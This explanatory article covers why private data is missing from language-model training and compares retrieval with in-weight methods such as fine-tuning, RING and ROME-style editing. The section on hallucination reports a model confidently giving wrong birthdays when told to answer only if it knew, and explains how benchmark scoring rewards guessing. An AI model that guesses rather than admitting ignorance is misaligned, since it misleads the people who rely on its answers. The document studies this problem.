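# Private information and language models: why public training data leaves it out, and how retrieval compares with training it into the weights

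## Why private information is missing from a model's training data

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of existing text, most of it from the public web, and learns many public facts in the process. Little of what firms keep in their own files or people keep in their mailboxes is in that collection. For example, Wexcombe Pumps, an invented manufacturer, buys its iron castings from a single supplier under a contract that renews once a year. Anyone in its purchasing office can look up the renewal date in a minute, but a model trained only on public text would have to guess. This is partly because of how developers gather text and partly because of a limit that more training on the same text would not remove.

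Private information here means facts that are either unrecorded or recorded only where an organisation or person, and those they permit, can read them. Much of what a firm's staff know is never written down, such as the fact that a supplier doesn't mind a late signature. A contract's renewal date is written down, but perhaps only in one PDF on a shared drive that outsiders cannot open.

A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine which token it will produce next. A token is a word or part of one, about three quarters of an English word on average. Training sets the weights in two stages. In pretraining, by far the larger stage, an algorithm works through the corpus (the collection of training text) and adjusts the weights slightly at every point to make the token that came next more probable. Post-training then teaches the model to answer questions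 and follow instructions. Afterward, the developer freezes the weights, so using the model does not change them.

A model can also get a fact from its context, the text it receives with a question. If a buyer at Wexcombe pastes in the contract, the model can read the date from it. This doesn't change the model's weights, so it doesn't help the next person who asks in a new conversation.

There are two ways to give a model a private fact. Retrieval means searching a store of records when a question arrives and adding the results to the model's context. In-weight updating is any method that stores the fact in the model's weights, by changing existing weights or adding new ones, so that the model can answer without a document in its context.

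### Building a training corpus

Most of a corpus comes from a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. The best-known open crawl comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit whose archive holds over 300 billion web pages and grows by 3 to 5 billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Large developers use it and also run their own crawlers. The European Union's AI Act requires them to publish a summary of what they trained on. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl and the company's own crawler, GPTBot, among the sources of a corpus of more than 10 trillion text tokens. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists much the same sources, with ClaudeBot as the company's crawler.

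Wexcombe's contract is left out at the first step, crawling. Common Crawl does not collect pages that need a login. OpenAI did not design GPTBot to get past paywalls or captchas or to enter password-protected pages, and Anthropic has committed to having ClaudeBot respect such barriers. Email, workplace chats, intranets, shared drives and private code repositories all need a login. Later filtering doesn't affect this text, because it only removes material that a crawler has already fetched.

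Some public pages are missing too. A site's owner can post instructions to crawlers in a file named robots.txt. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a paper on building a corpus from openly licensed text, points to a sharp rise from mid-2023 in the number of websites that block AI crawlers, and treats it as a sign that many owners do not consent. If the castings supplier blocks these crawlers, even its press releases about Wexcombe may be absent.

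Developers filter out much of the text that crawlers collect before training on it. *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024), a blog post by Educating Silicon, estimates that the raw Common Crawl contains at least 100 trillion tokens and that FineWeb, a cleaned English subset of it, contains 15 trillion. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reviews other teams' filtering experiments and concludes that developers can use between 10% and 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without a significant loss of performance.

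Developers also filter training data for personal information. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* (2025) describes a tool that masks names, phone numbers and email addresses in training data, and that is meant to distinguish an official business address from a private individual's contact details. If a page from Wexcombe's files had ended up in the crawl, such a filter would probably have masked the purchasing manager's phone number but left the renewal date, which isn't personal information.

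Web text also contains many duplicates. Removing all of them would cut FineWeb by about 75%, to 3 or 4 trillion tokens, but FineWeb keeps some because full removal made the resulting models worse. As a result, a popular fact appears many times in training while an obscure one appears once or twice, and this difference matters for any private fact that leaks.

Not all training data is public. OpenAI and Anthropic disclose that they obtained private datasets from third parties, without naming them, and OpenAI also says it hired experienced professionals to create examples of real-world office work. Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives* reports that startups that shut down are selling their internal messages for AI training, some for hundreds of thousands of dollars. Futurism's *Whale Fall* connects this trade with demand for simulated workplaces in which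 developers train agents (models that work in steps and use tools such as search or email). The broker SimpleClosure is supposed to anonymise the material before a sale. If it does so thoroughly, a model could not learn the answer about Wexcombe even if the firm went bankrupt and sold its records, because the contract would no longer name the firm.

Outsiders cannot really tell how much other data of this sort goes into training. *GPAI Training Transparency*, by the research group AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), reports finding 80 of the training-data summaries that the AI Act requires and finding none for 46 other models. On a scale from A+ to F, the lab gave GPT-6 Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5's a C and a D+.

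### What providers may do with customers' text

If Wexcombe's contract reaches a training corpus, it will most likely be because someone at Wexcombe typed it into a chatbot. Whether the contract is then used for training depends mostly on the type of account that person used.

For individual accounts, both OpenAI and Anthropic now train on conversations but let users opt out. OpenAI reserves the right to train on what people enter into services such as ChatGPT unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance* (updated March 2026). Opting out covers only new conversations, and temporary chats are excluded from training whether or not the user opts out. In the GPT-6 Astra summary, OpenAI answered "No" when asked whether it trained on users' interactions with the model, but "Yes" when asked about its other products, naming ChatGPT and Codex, its coding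 tool. Presumably it answered "No" because nobody outside the company had used the new model yet, so the answer shouldn't be taken to mean that OpenAI doesn't train on chats.

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) let people on its Free, Pro and Max plans choose whether their chats and coding sessions train future models. The company keeps the data for five years if they allow it and for 30 days if they don't. Anthropic presented this as a new choice for users. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, written for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks such documents, described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the company had previously trained on a conversation only if the user had switched the setting on. Both descriptions fit, since Anthropic showed existing users a pop-up and required a decision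 by October 8, 2025. According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, even when the setting is off, the company may still use conversations that it flags for safety review and material that users send in as feedback.

OpenAI does not train on data from business accounts by default. Its help pages say this covers ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces and its programming interface (API), though an organisation can choose to share its data. Anthropic's 2025 change excluded its commercial services, including access to Claude through Amazon's and Google's clouds, and the July 2026 changes in its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* also concern only consumer accounts. So a contract stays out of training if an employee pastes it into her company's Enterprise workspace, but may be used for training if she pastes it into her own account with the training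 setting on.

Privacy law underlies these terms. European data-protection law distinguishes a controller, who decides why and how to process personal data, from a processor, who acts on the controller's instructions. Anthropic treats itself as a processor of its commercial customers' data, which leaves the customer in charge of it. Individuals also have rights, including a right to ask for deletion. Privacy is a serious obstacle to training on messages between private people. Villalobos and colleagues call such training "a grave violation of the privacy of the users" and expect legal challenges. Privacy law matters less for a castings contract, which is mostly not about people and is protected by confidentiality clauses and whatever the software provider has promised.

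In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), who all work at Google, list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the providers that say they don't train on business documents by default. They point out that this promise is hard to check, and propose a test. An auditor uploads documents that contain a rare marker and gives good ratings to answers with an odd stylistic habit, such as a particular string of emoji. If the provider trains on those documents, the marker should afterwards make the habit slightly more probable. They tried the test on 100 simulated training runs for each of two datasets, and half of the runs broke the promise. With planted material at 1% of the training data, the test caught 67% of the violators on one dataset and 60% on the other, at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

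That is a feasibility study, not an audit of any real provider. A new test was necessary because the study examined reinforcement learning, in which a model's answers earn rewards. This kind of training mostly shifts a model's style and leaves few specific facts behind. A provider that broke its word in this way would have breached Wexcombe's trust, but its model would probably still not have the renewal date.

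### How much text is private

Estimates of how much private data exists vary widely, mainly because they count different things. Educating Silicon starts its email estimate from about 350 billion messages a day, then removes 85% as spam and three quarters of the rest to account for messages with several recipients. It assumes 50 words per message and guesses that the average user keeps five years' worth. Villalobos and colleagues leave out email and count closed platforms, such as Facebook and Instagram, and messaging apps, at roughly a quadrillion tokens each. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, cites an estimate for the whole "private web", including health and financial records.

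| Estimate | Public text | Private or closed text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educating Silicon, web against stored email and messages | 60–160 trillion tokens of good quality | 1,850 trillion tokens | 12 to 31 |
| Educating Silicon, code | 0.78 trillion tokens | about 20 trillion tokens, part of it lost | about 26 |
| Villalobos and colleagues | 510 trillion tokens, unfiltered | about 2,000 trillion tokens, without email | about 4 |
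| *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* | the surface web | the private web | about 100 |

Private text probably outweighs public text by something like ten to one, though the true ratio could be several times higher or lower. Even the public total, the better known of the two, is uncertain. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the indexed web holds between 130 and 2,100 trillion tokens. Much larger ratios circulate. Trask and Strahm, in *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*, compare 180 to 200 zettabytes of digitised data with the few hundred terabytes used to train leading models, but they count data of every kind, including video, so their total is a poor guide to the amount of private text, such as contracts.

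None of these figures covers company documents as a separate category. Educating Silicon did not estimate them because people write far more emails than memos. Documents like Wexcombe's contract are therefore a tiny share of private text, but volume is a poor measure of value. Most of those 1,850 trillion tokens are small talk and newsletters. The contract is valuable because it is the only record of a particular fact.

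### Why a larger model does not help

Suppose a developer trains a model a hundred times larger on the same corpus. Write X for the renewal date, D for everything the developer trained on and W for the resulting weights. The mutual information I(X;D) measures, in bits, how much seeing D would reduce one's uncertainty about X on average, and it is zero exactly when the two are statistically independent. Training takes in D and some random numbers and puts out W, and at no point does it consult the contract. Once D is given, then, W has nothing further to add about X, which in symbols is I(X;W|D) = 0. One can split the information that D and W jointly carry about X in two ways:

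I(X;D) + I(X;W|D) = I(X;W) + I(X;D|W)

The second term on the left is zero, as just explained. The last term on the right cannot be negative. What remains is

I(X;W) ≤ I(X;D)

This is the data processing inequality. If D contains no information about the renewal date, the right-hand side is zero, so the left-hand side is zero too, and every date is exactly as probable given the weights as it was before training. If the date is equally likely to be any day of the year, the uncertainty is log₂ 365, about 8.5 bits, and the best guess is right one time in 365. The derivation doesn't depend on the number of weights, the training algorithm or the amount of computing power.

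An experiment comes close to testing this. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, took two standard sets of questions, one from Google searches and one on Wikipedia passages, and looked for the answers in the 97 million documents on which nanochat, a family of small open models, did its pretraining. For about two thirds of the search questions they found a document that really answered the question. On the questions without one, a nanochat model of 1.9 billion weights gave the right answer 0.8% of the time, and on the corresponding Wikipedia questions 1.5%. (The small remainder could be lucky guesses or documents that their search missed.)

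An answer depends on the weights and on the context, C, so by the same inequality the information it carries about X cannot exceed I(X; D, C). A remedy therefore has to add information about X to D or C. Retrieval puts the contract into C, and in-weight updating in effect adds it to D by training on it. Without either, even a more capable model has only a one in 365 chance of answering correctly.

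### Leaks, inferences and facts that appear once

If the training corpus contains any trace of a private fact, a model may still learn something about it, and such traces are more common than one might think. The castings supplier may announce that it has extended the agreement "for three years from the second quarter", which cuts the candidate dates from 365 to 91 and the missing information from about 8.5 bits to 6.5. A lawsuit could put the whole contract into a court file. Educating Silicon estimates that the US federal courts hold about 2.7 trillion tokens of documents. Anyone can buy them for ten cents a page, and a free archive has copies of about 1% of them.

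A model can sometimes infer private information that has never leaked. If it has read thousands of published commercial contracts, it may have learned that renewal dates cluster on January 1 and at the start of financial years. If so, its guess about the Wexcombe renewal date will be right far more often than one time in 365. Personal facts are even easier to infer, because people who write about their commute and their children's exams reveal their town and rough age without stating either. The inequality still holds, but the prior guess was better than it looked, because the public corpus does contain some information about X. The model still can't infer details peculiar to this contract, such as that the two firms signed late and the term therefore runs from March 19.

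Even when a private fact leaks into the training data, a model may not learn it. Gu and colleagues sorted their answerable questions by how many documents contained the answer, from "rare" (1 to 5) to "high" (51 or more). Without any document in the context, accuracy for the common facts was more than double that for the rare ones. Larger models recalled more. Models with 561 million weights answered about 0.4% of the answerable search questions exactly, the 1.9-billion model 19.6%, and the best model, with 2.2 billion, 25%. These models are tiny by current standards, and a frontier model surely retains many more rare facts, but even a larger model can't recall a fact that was never in its training data.

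Placing a passage with the answer in the context raised the 1.9-billion-parameter model's score on the same questions from 19.6% to 46.8%. It also made a fact's rarity matter less, but the models still did better on facts that appeared often in pretraining.

Theory also supports this. A bound that goes back to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) links errors to facts that appear only once in the training data. As restated in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the bound implies that if 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, one should expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong right after pretraining. Wexcombe's contract, pasted once into one personal chat account, would be such a fact.

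### What a model does when it lacks the fact

Gaps in a model's training data would be a minor problem if the model reliably declined to answer when it lacked the information. Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the lead author, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts in May 2025 it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, all of them wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

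The authors trace the habit to both stages of training. For pretraining, they imagine a test that mixes true statements half and half with plausible false ones, and they turn the model into a judge: it passes any statement to which it assigns a probability above a certain threshold. They then prove that a poor judge must also be a poor writer. In the simplest version,

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

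where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities match the training text at that threshold. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny, because each person has 364 wrong dates to one right one. Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small. And where the corpus has no trace of the dates, no judge can do much better than a coin toss, so the misclassification rate is near one half and the bound on errors climbs towards 100%. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors. It would also be a hopeless imitation of the training text, and that is why pretraining does not produce one.

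Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, and developers do use it to reduce false statements, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under these rules, a model that guesses Wexcombe's renewal date at random scores 1/365 of a point on average, while one that declines to answer scores zero. A random guess is useless to the purchasing office, but it raises the expected score, and developers tune their models to score well. Kalai and colleagues want existing leaderboards to change their scoring, because they doubt that a few extra tests for false statements would outweigh hundreds that reward guessing. If a wrong date lost one point, a random guess would lose 363/365 of a point on average, so "I don't know" would score much better.

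## The same news given by retrieval and by training

To compare retrieval fairly with training facts into the weights, researchers need facts that the model certainly lacks, and they need to supply the same facts each way. Firms rarely let researchers publish their contracts, so several groups have used news instead. Like Wexcombe's renewal date, an event that happened after the developer finished collecting training data is missing from the weights, and Wikipedia soon has a description of it that anyone can check.

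Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, collected Wikipedia's descriptions of events in the United States in 2024 and had two language models write more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions about them. They supplied the news, by retrieval or by one of two kinds of training, to three open models whose training data ended before 2024, and tested the models on the questions.

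News is an imperfect stand-in for a firm's files. The facts are new to the model, although it can guess some of them from what it knows about the people and places involved. But a Wikipedia article is tidy and its subject is clear. Wexcombe's shared drive might hold last year's castings contract, two drafts of this year's and an email that changes the date, with nothing to show which version applies. Scores on news probably overstate how well retrieval or training would work on Wexcombe's files.

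### From a question to four passages

Most of the work in retrieval happens before anyone asks a question. Yang and colleagues split the articles into chunks of 1,000 tokens, with a 300-token overlap between neighboring chunks, so that any passage of up to 300 tokens appears whole in at least one chunk. They then used an embedding model, BGE-large-en, to turn each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers. Developers train such models to give texts on the same subject vectors that point in similar directions. The vectors go into an index, a database built for finding nearby vectors quickly.

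When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector as well, and the index returns the chunks closest to it. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and the chunk's vector d:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Yang and colleagues took the 20 closest chunks.

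Computing the chunk vectors in advance makes this search fast but crude, because one vector has to represent up to 1,000 tokens whatever the question turns out to be. So a second model, a reranker, scores the 20 candidates again. It takes the question and one chunk together, which lets it relate the words of the question to the words of the chunk. Running it on the whole store for every question would take far too long, but 20 chunks are manageable. Yang and colleagues kept the four best.

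They put those four chunks into the prompt, followed by the question and its options. They also instructed the model to answer only from the passages and included three worked examples to show the format. They took the model's answer to be whichever letter, A to D, it gave the highest probability as the next token.

Each retrieval step can lose the fact. Suppose a buyer at Wexcombe asks when the castings contract renews. The clause with the date may mention only "the Agreement" and "the Supplier". If the word "castings" appears three pages earlier, the chunk with the date could easily rank 50th and never reach the reranker. *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026), a paper on private knowledge, notes that chunking scatters the evidence, that a fixed number of chunks may miss part of it, and that the chunks must share limited room in the context. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain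 Verticals* (2026) calls retrieval the default for companies whose model must answer questions about their own documents, but warns that a model will faithfully quote a wrong passage if the search returns one.

### Training on the same articles

Continued pretraining means further next-word training of an existing model on new documents. Nobody has to write questions. For a text of T tokens x₁, …, x_T, the algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce

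L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over all T tokens. A token that the model had given a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to this loss, and a token at 0.01 adds 4.6. The adjustments are therefore strongest where the text was hard to predict. In Wexcombe's contract, that would be at the date and hardly at all at the words "shall renew on". Afterwards the model has to answer closed-book, with no document in its context.

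Yang and colleagues left the original weights alone and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, of the low-rank kind called LoRA. For a weight matrix W, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + (α/r) B A

where B is a tall, narrow matrix with r columns and A a short, wide one with r rows. Training changes only A and B. With r = 16 on two matrices in each of Llama2-7B's 32 layers, that comes to about 8 million trainable weights, roughly 0.1% of the model. LoRA saves a great deal of memory, but the small number of weights also limits how much the model can change.

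Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example questions with the wanted answers. In its usual form the model learns to write the answer out. Yang and colleagues used a narrower form. They fitted the model with a small output layer that gives each of the options a score z₁, …, z_C and trained it, again through an adapter, to reduce

L = −log (exp(z_y) / Σ_c exp(z_c))

where y is the correct option. What they trained was thus a classifier, which can pick one of four options but cannot write a date. For training they used questions written by the model DeepSeek-R1, and for testing, questions written by GPT-4.

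### Scores on the events of 2023 and 2024

The comparison follows an earlier one at Microsoft, *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023), which used Wikipedia passages on US events from August to November 2023. GPT-4 wrote four questions on each passage and picked the two most specific. The researchers checked the results by hand, which left 910 questions with four options each. They tested three open models with 7 billion weights, retrieving up to five chunks with the same embedding model as Yang and colleagues but no reranker. The table gives the share of questions each model answered correctly. Random guessing would score 0.25.

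| Test and model | No new information | Continued pretraining | Retrieval | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovadia and colleagues, Mistral 7B | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.88 | not tested |
| Ovadia and colleagues, Llama2 7B | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.59 | not tested |
| Ovadia and colleagues, Orca2 7B | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.88 | not tested |
| Yang and colleagues, Mistral 7B | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
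| Yang and colleagues, Llama2 7B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Yang and colleagues, Llama2 7B Instruct | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

In the 2023 test, continued pretraining taught the models almost nothing and lowered Llama2's accuracy from 0.35 to 0.22, which is worse than guessing. Ovadia and colleagues then had GPT-4 paraphrase each passage ten times and trained on all the versions. That raised accuracy to 0.59 for Mistral, 0.39 for Llama2 and 0.57 for Orca2. In all three models, accuracy rose steadily with the number of paraphrases, which suggests that repeating one wording teaches a model little.

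They also gave retrieved passages to models that had already trained on the news. This did worse than retrieval alone in every case, even though the models had two chances at each fact. Mistral fell from 0.88 to 0.81 and Llama2 from 0.59 to 0.33, so the training seems to have damaged Llama2's ability to use retrieved passages. Paraphrases reduced this damage but didn't remove it.

Retrieval had its own weakness. On the school and college subjects that Ovadia and colleagues also tested, the best number of chunks to retrieve varied between models and subjects without any visible pattern. On anatomy questions, Mistral scored 0.62 with one chunk, 0.68 with two and 0.63 with three. Some of this may be noise, because the anatomy test has only 135 questions, but a firm would still have to choose how many chunks to retrieve.

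Yang and colleagues also asked harder, multi-hop questions, which require the model to combine several facts. On questions about the 2024 events, retrieval more than doubled accuracy in all three models, while continued pretraining added 4 to 7 percentage points. They ran the same comparison on QASC, a set of eight-option science questions with a supporting collection of 17 million sentences. Without retrieval or further training, the models scored 0.34 to 0.46, depending on the model and the branch of science. They scored 0.34 to 0.45 after continued pretraining, 0.60 to 0.76 with retrieval, and 0.78 to 0.87 after supervised fine-tuning.

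It would be premature to conclude from these numbers that a firm should have questions written about its documents and train a model on them.

### How far to trust the best score

Many test questions must have been near-copies of training questions because of how Yang and colleagues made them. They cut the event descriptions into pieces of 200 tokens, about 150 words, and had DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 each write two questions on every piece. So for most test questions by GPT-4, the classifier had probably trained on two questions by DeepSeek about the same 150 words, and a passage that short contains only a few facts worth asking about. In the Wexcombe example, the model would have learned the renewal date because someone had already written a question about it and supplied the answer.

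The classifier may also have learned things that have nothing to do with the news. Multiple-choice questions written by language models tend to contain patterns, such as a right option that is longer or more precise than the wrong ones, and a classifier trained on thousands of examples can pick these up. In the QASC result, supervised fine-tuning roughly doubled the models' scores even though much of the science was probably in their pretraining already, which suggests that a good part of the gain came from learning how to take the test. Yang and colleagues note that supervised fine-tuning can mix up learning facts with learning the patterns of a task. A cleaner design would have trained on questions about half of the events and tested on the other half.

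Retrieval, meanwhile, used a frozen reader, meaning that the model answering from the passages got no further training. The reader's earlier training made a difference. With retrieved passages, the version of Llama2 already trained to follow instructions scored 0.75, against 0.67 for the plain version. A reader trained on the question format would presumably do better still, but the experiment didn't include one. It also had no gold-context condition, in which the model gets exactly the right passage, so it is hard to say whether the 25% to 35% of answers that were wrong came from the search or from the reading. The search was also limited by BGE-large-en, which accepts at most 512 tokens. If the chunks really were 1,000 tokens long, the second half of each had no effect on its vector.

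The settings for continued pretraining were weaker still. Yang and colleagues prepared chunks of 1,000 tokens with an overlap of 200, but also list a limit of 300 tokens per training sequence. If both figures are right, the model trained on only the first 300 tokens of each chunk and missed more than 60% of the news. The adapter also changed only the query and value matrices of the attention layers, which control how information moves between words. Much research locates stored facts mainly in the feed-forward layers, which the adapter did not change. A gain of 4 to 7 points under these conditions is weak evidence of what continued pretraining can do when done well.

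All three models are also old and small. *RING* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent test with larger models, avoids several of these problems. It uses about 170,000 Chinese news documents from June and July 2025, about 342 million tokens, translated into English. The models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, predate the news. GPT-5 wrote 10,000 test questions, and the models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list.

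| Method, on the English questions | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Seconds before the answer starts (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new information | 6.8% | 7.3% | 0.30 |
| Training a LoRA adapter | 21.4% | 22.7% | 0.34 |
| Training all weights | 26.9% | 28.8% | 0.39 |
| Retrieval, closest chunk only | 33.8% | 31.8% | 1.81 |
| Retrieval, 10 chunks reranked to 3 | 39.5% | 38.3% | 4.05 |
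| RING | 35.1% | 41.2% | 0.40 |

Retrieval still beats ordinary training here, but by much less than in the older tests, and neither does well. Even the best retrieval pipeline got about 60% of the questions wrong, although the store it searched contained every answer.

Xu and colleagues' method, RING, is designed to build the search into the weights. It copies the feed-forward part of each layer, keeps the original frozen and stores the news in the copy. For each token, a small router chooses between the two. The model first undergoes continued pretraining on all the documents, then supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to write out the relevant passage from memory before answering. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards it for recalling the right passage and reaching the right answer. This last stage lifted accuracy on the 8B model from 28.4% to 35.1%.

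The continued pretraining used the test documents, but neither of the later stages did. The example questions could therefore teach the model how to recall and use what it had stored, but not the answers to the test. The experiment on the 2024 events lacked this control, which matters for interpreting the scores of 0.81 to 0.88. In-weight updating can rival a good retrieval pipeline, and answer about ten times faster on the 8B model, but only with elaborate training.

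Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the speed has drawbacks. Someone has to retrain the model whenever the documents change, and the passage it recalls may be a paraphrase or a distortion, so nobody can cite it as they would the document. This is a serious objection for contracts, because a purchasing manager checking a renewal date needs the clause itself.

### Changing one fact in the weights

The events of 2024 are over, so their descriptions will not change much, but Wexcombe's contract will. Suppose the two firms agree to move the renewal date from March 19 to June 1. With retrieval, someone replaces the file in the store and makes sure the old one is gone. If the date is in the weights, the model has to learn the new date and stop giving the old one.

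Hou, An and colleagues (2026), in *From Memorization to Absorption*, treat adding facts and overwriting old ones as separate abilities and test each. For adding, they used 776 documents whose contents were new to their base model, Qwen3-4B. For overwriting, they had the model write an encyclopedia page on a subject, to get its current version of the facts, and then had a stronger model rewrite the page with different names and dates. After training the base model on the rewritten pages, they sampled several answers to each question and counted a failure if any of them gave the old version. This strict test is sensible for a firm, since a model that gives the old renewal date one time in ten would still cause trouble. They also found that after supervised fine-tuning alone, the model recalled facts in the format of its training questions but failed when a question used other words or needed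 two facts at once.

Retraining for every changed date takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for ways to alter one fact directly. Kevin Meng and colleagues published the best-known method, ROME, in 2022. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains how ROME and its successors work. These methods treat a feed-forward layer as a lookup table. An input vector k, the key, is multiplied by a weight matrix W, and the product Wk, the value, carries information associated with the key. For a sentence such as "The Wexcombe castings contract renews on", the key is the model's internal activation at the last token of the subject, here "contract".

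ROME first finds the value that would make the model complete the sentence correctly. It does so by leaving the weights alone and adjusting the vector v until "June 1" becomes the most likely continuation. Then it looks for the smallest disturbance to the matrix that maps k to v:

minimise ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖² subject to (W + Δ)k = v

K₀ and V₀ are the keys and values of many facts that the model already holds and should keep. If V₀ = WK₀, so that the matrix already handles the old facts correctly, the problem has an exact solution. Writing C = K₀K₀ᵀ, it is

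Δ = (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Multiplying the update by k gives v − Wk, the missing amount, which confirms the formula. The factor C⁻¹ shifts the change toward directions that the old keys rarely use, so an edit to one contract can leave the model's knowledge of Norway's capital unchanged. The edit takes a short search for v and some linear algebra, with no training on documents.

MEMIT, by the same group, edits thousands of facts together. It minimises a weighted sum of the errors on new and old facts, rather than requiring every new fact to fit perfectly. This works well when all the facts are edited in one batch, but private facts arrive over time. Liu and colleagues ran 10,000 edits on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one after another. MEMIT and a later method, AlphaEdit, had both failed by about 2,000 edits, losing the new facts and much of the model's general language ability. The same number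 of edits in one batch did little harm.

This happens because MEMIT's formula protects the keys of pretraining but not those of earlier edits, so each new edit can disturb the ones before it. Liu and colleagues prove that the upper bound on the size of the weights then grows in proportion to the number of edits. If the earlier keys are also protected, as in AlphaEdit, the bound grows only logarithmically. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) describes the damage differently, as repeated updates distorting the dominant directions of the weight matrices, on which the model's general abilities depend.

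Liu and colleagues propose an update that keeps a running summary of every key so far and measures the required change from the original weights. In exact arithmetic, this gives the same matrix after each edit as redoing the whole batch, and the bound stops growing. Rounding errors can still build up over a long sequence of edits.

### Half a million changes to Wikidata

Most tests of editing used small sets of invented changes. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) built a much larger test from Wikidata, the structured database behind Wikipedia. They compared snapshots from February to July 2024, picked out new and changed facts, and had a language model turn each one into a question and answer. The result, WikiBigEdit, has 506,035 pairs in eight successive steps. As a stand-in for private records, it is closer to a customer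 database than to a contract because every fact is a short, separate statement, but it does capture the constant stream of changes.

The study ran five models with 7 or 8 billion weights through the stream. The editing methods included ROME, MEMIT and WISE, which stores edited copies of weight matrices and picks among them when a question arrives. For comparison, the study also tested retrieval and two kinds of continual fine-tuning. Its very simple retrieval system stored each question with its answer, searched for similar questions and placed the two nearest pairs in the context.

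ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred updates. WISE lasted longer, but within 10,000 updates its performance had fallen to that of the unedited model. The table shows results for the other methods, averaged over the five models and all eight steps. "Unchanged facts" are related questions whose answers should have stayed the same, and "two-hop" questions require combining two of the new facts.

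| Thede and colleagues, accuracy | New facts | Reworded | Two-hop | Unchanged facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 45% | 43% | 40% | 45% |
| Retrieval | 97% | 84% | 49% | 54% |
| Continual LoRA fine-tuning | 53% | 47% | 37% | 38% |
| The same, with merging | 63% | 58% | 47% | 56% |

The 45% accuracy in the first row looks oddly high, since the facts are mostly new to the models. Thede and colleagues elsewhere count 82% of the questions as unsolved before any update, so their accuracy measure probably gives credit for partly right answers. The comparison between methods is more reliable than the accuracy figures themselves.

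Retrieval scored 97% when the test question was identical to the stored one. Its 84% on reworded questions is a better guide to how well it works, and its score fell to 73% when the researchers had the questions rephrased in the voice of a pirate, a detective or a caveman. Retrieval also roughly doubled the time the model needed per question.

Retrieval failed on almost all two-hop questions. For example, given that the podcast is named after the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod, one can ask who makes the product the podcast is named after. The question doesn't contain the word "iPod", so a search by similarity is unlikely to find the fact about Apple. Retrieval found both facts in only 10% of cases, and even with both in the context, the models rarely combined them. A buyer at Wexcombe would have the same problem when asking for the phone number of the person who manages the castings account,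 if one record names the person and another lists the number.

The fine-tuning rows show catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge or skill through training on new material. Thede and colleagues trained one adapter on each step's questions in turn. This worked fairly well for about the first 100,000 updates. Accuracy then fell back to the starting level and sometimes below it, and the 38% on unchanged facts means the models had lost things they knew before the experiment. One of the five models, Mistral, degraded badly and averaged 29% on the new facts. A larger adapter, with rank 64 instead of 4, forgot more and was less stable.

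Merging helped a great deal. After each step, Thede and colleagues moved the model only a quarter of the way from its old weights toward the newly trained ones, and started the next step from there. The model learned more slowly at first but forgot little, and by about 100,000 updates it had overtaken plain fine-tuning.

Training on whole documents causes the same forgetting as training on short facts. Xu and colleagues trained the 8B model on their news in instalments, and as the total grew from 20,000 documents to 100,000, the accuracy of the fully trained model fell from about 27% to about 12%. Replay, which mixes some of the original data back into each round, slowed the decline. RING stayed above 30% accuracy throughout, largely because it stores new material apart from the old weights.

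Retrieval also has a kind of forgetting. In the Wikidata test, accuracy on reworded questions from earlier steps fell as the store grew, because it held more similar entries and only two could go in the context. The facts were still in the store, and a better search could have found them, whereas facts lost from the weights need new training.

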